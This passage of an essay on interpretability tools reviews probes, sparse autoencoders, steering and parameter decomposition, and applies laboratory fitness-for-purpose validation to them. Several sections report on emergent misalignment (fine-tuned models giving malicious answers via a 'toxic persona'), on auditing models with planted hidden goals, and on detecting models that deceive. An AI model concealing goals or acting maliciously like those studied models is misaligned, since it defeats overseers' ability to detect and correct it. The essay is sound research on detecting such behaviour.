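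A probe trained on the reconstruction still did fairly well, so reconstruction error can't explain why single latents did so badly. The dictionary may lack the right latents, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model represents, in which case even a perfect dictionary could do worse than a probe. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, but their results don't separate them.

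The dictionary also helped the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Without the dictionary, the probe might have learned to detect punctuation, though the researchers think they could have found the problem in other ways, given more time.

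### 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit SAEs poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising a basketball player's name to predicting whether a headline had appeared on the front page.

The researchers imagined someone who already has five standard kinds of classifier. For each dataset, this person picks the classifier that does best on validation data and measures it on test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options, repeated the process, and checked whether the test score improved. This is fairer than training many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score, because some would score well by luck.

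With plenty of balanced data, the imagined user picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class as rare as 5% of the data, or flipping up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes had no advantage in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because the text was in another language.

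Kantamneni and Engels describe in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing. When they combined latents from every token in a text, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline used only the last token. Against a baseline that also used every token, the win rate fell to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues' earlier positive result for SAE classifiers also relied on a last-token baseline, although Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies differ in other ways.

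A commenter on the post argued that even an ideal dictionary might lose to ordinary probes. Some tasks may depend on concepts that the model doesn't represent along any direction at the layer tested, or that consist of many smaller features. An ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues, which a probe on 16 latents can't do. Someone replying accepted that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovery, but added that a dictionary would be much less useful in practice if it captured the model's concepts and missed the ones people need.

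I think the commenter is right about what the study can establish.

The study is good evidence that ordinary probes are the better choice for classifying text, but weak evidence about whether latents match the model's own features.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

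| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, which should have given the SAEs an advantage, but a language model had written those descriptions and many were shallow or inaccurate. Using the labelled examples to choose a latent closed about nine-tenths of the detection gap between SAEs and difference in means, so most of the gap came from choosing the wrong latent, not from the lack of a good one. The detection test was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, did about as well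 as the latents chosen with labels.

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, which matters for controlling a model but reveals little about its internals. Among the methods that add a direction, the linear probe steered surprisingly badly given how well it detected concepts. To see how this can happen, suppose the activation is (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of an unrelated property that averages zero. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels n and recovers s exactly. But the model represents the concept along (1, 0) and the unrelated property along (1, 1), so adding (1, −1) adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated property. The difference in means is (1, 0), so adding it changes only the concept.

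Even a detector that makes no mistakes can therefore be a poor guide to the direction a model uses. This is a reason not to treat "supervised methods" as one tool.

### Later tests with better latents and newer dictionaries

Several teams have since improved SAE steering by choosing latents differently. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. The output latents steered much better, while the input latents were fairly ineffective even when their descriptions seemed relevant.

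Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak link between how easy an SAE's latents were to describe and how well they could be used to steer the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering in roughly 65% of pairs. They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the method of Arad and colleagues. Among the selected latents, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

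Such gains can come partly from leaving out concepts that are hard to steer. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore reports steering scores alongside coverage, the share of concepts that remain after filtering. Its filter improved the overall result by 23% over no filtering. But a filter can't help someone who needs a particular concept if the only latent for it steers badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose latents by matching them to users' tags on posts from public question-and-answer forums, instead of relying on automatic descriptions. For several forums, the best-matched latents steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had in AxBench. Prompting still did better. It also scored higher than it had in AxBench, perhaps because the tags were simpler concepts, so the SAE scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The result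 shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than AxBench suggested, but the researchers needed labelled data to find them.

CLaS-Bench tests how well a method steers a model to answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the simpler method, using directions computed from raw activations, scored 84.5, while directions computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

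Newer dictionaries have improved detection only slightly. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat older SAEs on a small standard benchmark but improved on them only marginally across Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features, so the target features definitely exist. On F1, which is high only if a detector finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, supervised probes averaged 0.974 there, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The artificial activations therefore contain information that the SAEs fail to isolate, although the probes had labels for every feature.

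*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to reversing the result. Its method learns a dictionary but solves for the feature strengths separately for each activation instead of using a fixed encoder. On eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using these strengths averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 95.62% for linear probes and 94.63% for a standard SAE. The lead over linear probes is tiny, but the method beat the SAE on all eight datasets.

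### Limits of supervised methods

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that linear probes became unreliable when the test data combined concepts that had never appeared together in training. They used artificial activations in which several concepts overlapped, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. If concept A appeared only with B during training, for example, a probe for A might learn to rely partly on B, which would be absent when the test data paired A with C instead.

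A method given the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy on such new combinations. With up to 500 concepts, a learned dictionary reached 92% and the linear probe 83%. With more concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and fell behind the probe. Standard SAEs had no consistent advantage at any size. The experiment shows that a good enough dictionary could beat a probe. However, the tests on real text included no deliberately withheld combinations, so it is unclear how often the probe's weakness on new combinations matters in language models.

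Supervised methods also need labelled examples, which may be scarce for the behaviours that matter most. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

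These results are encouraging for rare behaviours, but Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that success with it does not guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misalignment. Someone also has to recognise and label the first few examples, which is impossible if a model deceives people so well that nobody notices.

Labels also create artifacts, as when the first refusal direction mixed harmfulness with refusal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, and warns that it may also reflect the responses' content or style. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as happened with rhyme at the line break. To fix these mistakes, researchers need different examples or an intervention, because more labelled examples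 of the same kind would not help.

### The misalignment latents

The OpenAI study of misaligned personas is a good test of whether dictionaries find things that simpler methods miss. Betley and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

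They trained their SAE on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary text. They kept ten latents that fine-tuning had strengthened and that could cause misalignment. Several of these corresponded to kinds of character, such as the "toxic persona". Subtracting that latent's direction from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. They limited the strength of steering so that no more than 10% of responses became incoherent.

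The latent was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. The average increase in its activation separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did. This result is more demanding than successful steering alone because it concerns changes that fine-tuning produced without any intervention, but it covers only the models they analysed.

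Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose work the OpenAI paper cites, reached part of the same result at about the same time with a simpler method. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they computed difference-in-means directions for models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets, and these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one such direction throughout a model reduced its misaligned responses from 17% to 0.25%.

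Researchers did not need a dictionary to discover that misaligned models share a direction, or that removing it restores mostly normal behaviour. Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't mean misalignment has only one dimension, and the same caution applies to refusal. When they removed the direction only from what the fine-tuned weights added to the activations, misalignment fell only to 13%, so most of the effect apparently did not require those weights to write the direction themselves.

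The dictionary helped researchers interpret the direction. Soligo and colleagues' method used a contrast between misaligned and aligned behaviour to find a direction that separates them, but this alone could not show what the misaligned answers have in common with other kinds of text. An SAE latent comes with many ordinary texts on which it is active, and those texts suggested that the fine-tuned models were drawing on representations of toxic characters. Reasoning models' mentions of a "bad boy" persona independently supported this idea. Researchers could also look for texts that lie far along a difference-in-means direction, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with a probe to find accidental patterns in their datasets, but such a direction may blend several personas that the SAE represents separately.

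### Simpler tools or better ones

When researchers already know what they are looking for, these comparisons support using simpler tools rather than waiting for better ones. If a linear probe scores 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, a future dictionary can barely improve on that test. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying a well-tuned probe for prediction, and directions computed from raw activations for control, before turning to a dictionary. They think an SAE is more attractive when researchers want to explore, or to reuse one set of latents for many questions.

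Smith and colleagues responded to their own results in much this way. They made basic SAE research a lower priority but continued to study models. They planned to compare models before and after training, and to examine models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. They kept SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said that future work should focus on understanding SAEs' limitations rather than gradually improving reconstruction.

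The comparisons are less informative about unknown behaviours. Researchers usually apply supervised methods to behaviours they have already noticed, including some, such as refusal, that developers deliberately trained into the model. A high success rate on these behaviours does not show how well the methods would work on one that nobody suspects. A dictionary that fails as a classifier may also still be a useful source of ideas.

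Kantamneni and Engels found that SAEs made problems in their datasets much easier to spot, although ordinary probes could eventually reveal the same problems. They suggest that SAEs might outperform other methods when people have to do a lot of interpretive work in a short time. The auditing experiments with hidden behaviours came close to those conditions, and SAEs helped little there. But the tools that did better were already available, so that result is another reason to change tools rather than wait.

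## Fitness for purpose as the standard for a tool

Comparing two tools shows which does better at a task, but not whether either is good enough to support a conclusion. Premise 3 implies that current tools are not good enough, but it doesn't specify for what purpose. Chemists and medical researchers face the same question whenever they rely on an imperfect measurement, and they answer it by testing whether the method is good enough for a stated use.

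### Verification and validation

Metrologists, who study measurement, distinguish between meeting a specification and being suitable for a use. Their international vocabulary, *VIM3*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines verification as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements" and validation as verification "where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". For example, a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water must be validated again before a laboratory uses it on human blood serum.

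If a team requires its sparse dictionary to explain at least 80% of the variance and it explains 85%, the team has verified the dictionary. To validate it for finding rare features, the team would also have to show that dictionaries above 80% usually find them. It is doubtful that they do, since a dictionary can lose a rare feature with almost no effect on its score. Much of the evidence for premise 1 has the same gap, because a reconstruction score means little until someone has shown which uses it is adequate for.

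*The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (Magnusson and Örnemark, 2014), a guide from the European laboratory network Eurachem, calls a result fit for its intended use if people can rely on it with confidence when they make a decision. Such a result can still have a large uncertainty. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the vocabulary, gives the example of traces of dioxin in chicken, where an uncertainty of 100% would be fully appropriate. If the permitted limit is a hundred times higher than the reading, the chicken is well within the limit even if the true amount is double.

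In Magnusson and Örnemark's procedure, the laboratory decides what the method must achieve, measures how well it performs, and compares the two. If the method falls short, the laboratory can develop it further, relax the requirement, or rethink whether it needs the analysis. The objection to interpretability tools covers only the first option. But a researcher can also keep the tool and make a weaker claim, which is equivalent to relaxing the requirement.

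Eurachem's *Guides* recommend setting the target values, the test materials and the rule for judging the method before any experiment begins. Otherwise, people can choose a standard that their method happens to meet.

### The use determines how much testing is needed

Magnusson and Örnemark give an example from the pharmaceutical industry. For a test that only identifies a substance, laboratories normally check that similar substances do not affect the result. For a test that shows an impurity is below a permitted limit, they also determine the smallest amount the test can detect. For a test that measures the amount of an impurity, they also need to check accuracy, precision and range.

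Claiming that a model lacks some mechanism resembles testing for a permitted limit. Without a known detection limit, "we found none" could mean that the mechanism was absent or that the method could not have found it.

Medical researchers apply the same idea to biomarkers, measurable signs of a biological process such as the level of a protein in the blood. In *Fit-for-Purpose Method Development and Validation for Successful Biomarker Measurement* (2006), Jean Lee and colleagues proposed matching the amount of validation to the intended use of the data. An exploratory study needs less validation than a trial whose results will decide whether a drug reaches patients, and researchers can add more as the biomarker becomes more important.

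The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the specified use of a biomarker in drug development its "context of use". For example, the FDA has accepted total kidney volume for selecting patients for trials in polycystic kidney disease, because it helps predict whose kidneys will deteriorate. Accepting slower kidney growth as a sign that a drug works requires different evidence.

In its 2018 guidance, the FDA asked for full validation of biomarker measurements that support an approval decision, and let companies judge how much validation was needed in early development. In its January 2025 guidance, the FDA uses the requirements for drug measurements as the starting point for biomarkers, while recognising that not all of them will apply.

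Interpretability researchers could write down a context of use for each tool, such as flagging English conversations with a particular model for human review. A latent could be fit for this use even if it missed half of the relevant conversations, as long as it found many more than random sampling would. The same latent would be useless for certifying that the model never deceives its users.

### Performance characteristics

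Chemists divide the performance of a method into characteristics they can test separately. The table lists four of these characteristics and the two main kinds of test material, each with a possible counterpart in interpretability.

| | Question in a chemistry laboratory | Question about an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Do similar substances affect the reading? | Does a "deception" latent also respond to fiction or sarcasm? |
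| Detection limit | What is the smallest amount the method can detect? | How weak or rare can a feature be before the tool misses it? |
| Working range | At which concentrations are the results accurate enough? | For which models, layers and kinds of text does the tool work? |
| Robustness | Do small changes in the procedure alter the result? | Does the result change with the random seed, the dictionary size or the wording of a prompt? |
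| Blank | What is the reading when the substance is absent? | What does the tool find in a random network? |
| Reference material | Is the reading right for a sample with known contents? | Does the tool find planted features, known circuits or hidden goals? |

Chemists have a standard way to deal with poor selectivity. In chromatography, a mixture passes through a column, and each substance produces a peak as it leaves. A different substance can produce a peak at the expected time, so chemists repeat the test with a column that separates substances by a different principle. The original refusal direction had a similar problem, which Zhao and colleagues addressed by adding prompts where harm and refusal did not occur together.

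According to the *Guide to Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (Barwick and Tsimillis, 2026), confirming the identity of a substance likewise requires techniques based on different physical or chemical principles. By this standard, two sparse autoencoders with different seeds cannot confirm each other's latents. A transcoder and activation patching come closer to meeting it, because patching uses no dictionary.

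To find a detection limit, researchers could plant a feature at lower and lower strengths, or in fewer and fewer texts, until the tool missed it. Korznikov and colleagues came close to such a test with artificial activations, from which their SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. A curve showing the chance of recovery at each frequency would be more useful than the explained variance to someone looking for a rare feature.

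A tool's working range is easy to overlook. Claude's refusal of a request in scrambled capitals was outside the range of Anthropic's transcoder, as the many error nodes showed. Steering can also go outside the range by pushing activations far beyond their natural values. A laboratory that adopts a method others have validated only has to confirm that it works in its own laboratory. Researchers could similarly validate a tool on one model and run fewer checks on the next, but only if the models are alike in the relevant ways, and they may be very different.

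Even the tests of tools can lack robustness. Chanin ranked four similar SAEs by how accurately their single best latents detected concepts, then by how accurately their ten best did. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.4, so an SAE that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other. On several tests, the top-ranked SAE was different for each of three training seeds.

### Blanks and reference materials

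The IUPAC Gold Book defines a *blank material* as one that contains none of the substance of interest, or as little as possible. Chemists use several kinds. *Blanks in Method Validation* (Cantwell, 2025) describes a procedural blank, often water, that goes through every step of the analysis and so reveals contamination at any stage. A sample blank is the real material without the substance, such as urine without a particular drug, and shows whether anything else in the material affects the reading.

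A random network is similar to a procedural blank for a sparse dictionary, because researchers can run the whole procedure on it. A frozen dictionary is a blank for the benchmarks, where the dictionary is the sample and the benchmark is the method, because it contains as little learned structure as possible. Both kinds of blank gave high readings, so researchers should compare a score with the blank's score rather than with zero or chance.

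A sample blank would be a normally trained model that is known to lack the mechanism. Chemists sometimes have no such material either because, as Cantwell notes, some compounds are so widespread that no sample is free of them. Laboratories may then measure the small amount already present and correct for it, or make an artificial sample, such as seawater mixed from salts. A language model trained on internet text has presumably learned to represent deception, so it can't serve as a blank for that concept. For a planted goal, the best blank is probably the same model before the goal was planted.

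Interpretability already has several kinds of reference material. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. "Short" and "starts with S" are related in the same way, so the trees reproduce the conditions for absorption. InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), contains small networks, similar to language models, trained to implement known circuits. AuditBench, at the other end of the scale, contains 56 models with hidden behaviours.

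### What current benchmarks test

Chanin's audit of SAEBench checks the benchmark's tests much as a laboratory validates a method. But SAEBench scores are meant to rank dictionaries. A good ranking helps a developer choose between two designs, but it doesn't show that the better one is good enough to support any particular claim about a model. For instance, nobody has established what probing score a dictionary needs before a researcher can rely on it to find a safety-relevant concept.

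MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025), is closer to a test of fitness for purpose because it tests methods on two specific uses. The first is finding the parts of a model that carry out a task, such as arithmetic or answering a multiple-choice question. The second is finding where the model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer. Researchers test the second by swapping the supposed representation between prompts and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Supervised methods did best on this test, while SAE latents did no better than single neurons.

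A researcher who wants to locate a known variable can use MIB's results directly. Those results are less relevant to someone searching for an unknown mechanism, because the benchmark specifies the variable in advance.

### What positive and negative results are worth

Many claims in interpretability are about whether a mechanism is present, not how much of it there is. Chemists call this kind of testing qualitative analysis. It produces a classification instead of a number, according to Eurachem's *New Guide on performance and uncertainty in qualitative analysis*. Examples include finding the source of an oil spill or detecting accelerant in fire debris. *Quantifying uncertainty in qualitative analysis* recommends Bayes' theorem for such tests because it accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

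Suppose a tool detects a mechanism 60% of the time when it is present and reports it 5% of the time when it is absent. Before using the tool, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the mechanism. In 1,000 cases, 200 models would have the mechanism and 800 would not. The tool would give 120 true positives and 40 false positives, so a positive result raises the researcher's estimate to 75% (120/160). It would also give 80 false negatives and 760 true negatives, so a negative result lowers the estimate only to about 10% (80/840).

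da Silva (2023), in *Traceability and uncertainty of qualitative analysis results*, gives the general formula. If P is the belief before the test and O = P/(1 − P) is the corresponding odds, the belief after the test is

O × LR / (O × LR + 1)

LR is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the mechanism is present than if it is absent. Here it is 0.60/0.05 = 12 for a positive result and 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42 for a negative one. A positive result from this tool is strong evidence and a negative one is weak evidence, whatever the researcher believed beforehand. The final belief still depends on the starting point:

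| Belief before | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

At a starting belief of 20%, the tool is fit to support a claim that the mechanism is present, at least well enough to justify a closer look. It is not fit to support a claim that the mechanism is absent if a 10% chance of being wrong is too high, as it would be for a dangerous hidden goal. Premise 3 treats the tool as either adequate or inadequate, but it can be adequate for one claim and inadequate for the other.

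For a single negative result to lower the belief from 20% to 1%, the tool would have to detect the mechanism about 96% of the time. Four negative results from separate tools with the same error rates would also be enough, but only if the tools missed different cases. Running one tool four times would help much less, because a dictionary with no latent for the mechanism will miss it every time.

These calculations need both error rates. With the best tool in AuditBench, an agent found the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs, which is close to the invented 60%. But an auditor would also need to know how often the agent reports a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

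Measuring the rates can take a lot of work. Da Silva says that a reliable estimate of a 1% false positive rate takes about 1,000 tests, which would produce only about ten false positives. Suppose researchers try the invented tool on 100 blanks and get five false positives. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the final belief after a positive result could be anywhere from 57% to 90%. Researchers can easily generate thousands of test cases for a claim about single prompts, but each test case for a claim about whole models requires another trained model.

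The false positive rate must also apply to the whole search, not just to one check. Suppose the researcher tests 20 latents, only one of which could represent the mechanism, and reports a positive result if any of them passes. If each irrelevant latent passes 5% of the time, independently of the others, the search will give a positive result in 64% of models without the mechanism and 85% of models with it. The likelihood ratio falls from 12 to about 1.3, and a positive result raises the belief from 20% to only 25%.

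The starting belief is often a guess, as da Silva acknowledges for chemistry. Researchers who disagree about it can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and if a paper reports both error rates, readers can use their own starting belief.

### Planted and natural cases

All of this depends on cases where researchers know the right answer. Nobody has a list of a real language model's features and mechanisms, so researchers have to measure error rates on cases they have planted and hope that natural ones are similar.

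Chemists often test a method by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample, which they call spiking. Magnusson and Örnemark warn that an added substance is usually less tightly bound to the material than one that was there naturally. The method can therefore extract it more easily, which makes the method look better than it is.

An alternative is an incurred material, which takes up the substance before anyone samples it. Examples are flour from cereal sprayed with herbicide as it grew, and baked goods whose dough contained egg-white powder. These samples are more realistic, but it is harder to know exactly how much of the substance they contain.

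Planted behaviours in language models may have the same weakness as spiked samples. Fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples to add a behaviour may leave an unusually clear trace in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about their own models. Emergent misalignment is more like an incurred material, because nobody trained the models directly to be malicious in unrelated conversations. The change is more natural, but researchers don't know in advance which mechanism a tool should find.

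Metrologists call a reference material commutable if it behaves like real samples under the same measuring conditions. Barwick and Tsimillis recommend choosing materials as close as possible to the samples that a laboratory normally tests. Artificial activations are probably furthest from this ideal, because their creators had to assume that features are directions. If some of a model's features are curved, a tool could pass every artificial test and still miss them.

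Biomarker researchers can partly check for commutability. The purified protein they use as a standard may differ from the form the body makes, so they dilute real blood samples step by step. If the readings fall as they do for the standard, the two forms at least behave alike in the test.

Interpretability researchers could try something similar with behaviours that come from fine-tuning. They could move a model's weights back towards their earlier values in steps, for both a planted behaviour and an incurred one, and compare how quickly the tool stops detecting each. A large difference would be a reason not to apply error rates measured on planted behaviours to natural cases, but similar results would not prove that the rates carry over, particularly to behaviours that arise during a model's original training.

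Psychologists face a more extreme version of the problem because they have no reference sample of intelligence or anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test of such a trait by whether its scores relate to other observations as a theory predicts. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that different methods of measuring one trait should agree, and that measures of different traits should not agree merely because they use the same method. In interpretability, a "planning" latent should predict the words that lead up to a rhyme, agree with the results of patching, and stay inactive when a model repeats a memorized poem. If it failed these tests, that would count against the label even though nobody knows the true mechanism.

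### How thermometers improved without a standard

Scientists had to build the first accurate thermometers without an accurate one to compare them with. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, examines how they did it.

A mercury thermometer measures temperature by how much the mercury expands. To check that mercury expands evenly, one would already need to know the temperature. The choice of liquid also affects the reading. If makers fill three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on each, and divide the space between into equal degrees, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26.

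People first judged temperature by touch, which can tell hot from cold but is unreliable. Early instruments without a scale mostly agreed with touch, so people had some reason to trust them and could then use them to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but the instrument gives the same reading in both cases.

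Scientists needed fixed points to put a numerical scale on a thermometer, and these were imperfect too. The temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and with how the water boiled. The temperature of steam varied less, and in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society in London recommended using steam to set the boiling point. In effect, researchers used thermometers to improve the fixed points that were meant to calibrate those same thermometers.

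In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities, so they were the better choice. Chang calls the overall process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to develop a better one, and use the better one to correct the original.

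This is a good reply to the claim that interpretability tools can never be validated without a complete list of a model's features. It also fits some of the field's history, since researchers have corrected one imperfect method with another. For example, Ma and Rui used patching to check their probe results on rhyme.

Regnault's test also applies to sparse dictionaries, and the large ones that Paulo and Belrose trained with different random seeds did badly on it. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because thermometers made from the same glass can agree and all be wrong.

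The comparison with thermometers has limits, however. A thermometer that works in water will also work in wine, because temperature is the same quantity in both. Mechanisms can differ between models, as they do for rhyme, so a tool's success on one model is weaker evidence that it will work on the next. Scientists also had about two centuries to refine thermometers on materials that stayed the same, whereas developers replace their models every few months.

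More importantly, Chang's account requires a rough standard to start from. Researchers have one for rhyme and refusal, because they can see whether a model rhymes or refuses and can intervene to change it. They have much less evidence about a goal that a model conceals in all its visible behaviour, and no equivalent of touch for detecting it. Until such a goal is revealed in some other way, researchers can estimate how often their tools would miss one only by testing the tools on goals they have planted themselves.

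## Whether better methods will remove the problem

Premise 4 is that better methods are attainable. Researchers have been improving sparse dictionaries for several years, and their results give some idea of what further improvement might achieve.

### What earlier improvements achieved

Newer and larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, but they have often been no better for the uses researchers care about. In dictionaries for GPT-2, allowing more active latents improved reconstruction but made rare latents less stable under paraphrase. In Anthropic's replacement models, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but predicted the effects of interventions less well.

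In one of the clearest gains, Matryoshka SAEs removed most absorption while explaining slightly less of the variance. Their designers knew which defect they wanted to remove, understood its cause and could measure it directly, but the nested design still made hedging worse.

An older tool may also have been better than people thought. Researchers moved from neurons to dictionaries because many neurons are polysemantic. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace circuits. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so this approach doesn't need a dictionary to reconstruct the activations.

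### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, instead of the activations it computes with them. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looked for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but only for a very narrow range of training settings, according to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). That paper introduced a replacement that uses much simpler components and learns to predict which ones matter on each input, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

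Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this into a method that works on a whole language model. They write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction v and writes to another direction u, and Δ is what the pieces leave over. A second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1, and penalizes any resulting change in the model's output. A piece with g = 0 must therefore be removable fully, partly or not at all, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 3, so the method has to treat both as important. This rule should prevent the lookup tables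 that transcoders can learn, because pieces that memorize other inputs would distort the output whenever training left them switched on.

The stochastic version picks the multipliers at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 per token. The number in use hardly changed when they varied the number available by a factor of eight, whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents regardless of how many they had. Parameter decomposition therefore seems to avoid feature splitting.

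The method still makes errors. When the researchers ran the model with only the pieces marked as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. This means the probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth, to the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. The method achieved a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the training objectives.

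The search for damaging combinations exposed a more serious weakness. After 20 steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, meaning the output had almost nothing to do with the original. Different random seeds also gave different pieces. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that the best matches between two decompositions of this model had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

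Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large component. For code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they found pieces specific to two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they swapped the directions that these pieces write to, the model wrote "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas, with little change on other text. The training objective did not include such swaps, so this is good evidence that the pieces carry the two associations. However, they tried swaps on only two pairs of pieces, and memorized phrases are an easy case. Their largest model was about the size of GPT-2 Small, and they expect frontier models to require several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known mechanisms to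 check the results against.

### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers could also simplify the model instead of improving the tool. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. To find the circuit for a task, they removed parts of the model by replacing their activations with their averages. They removed as many as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability for the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

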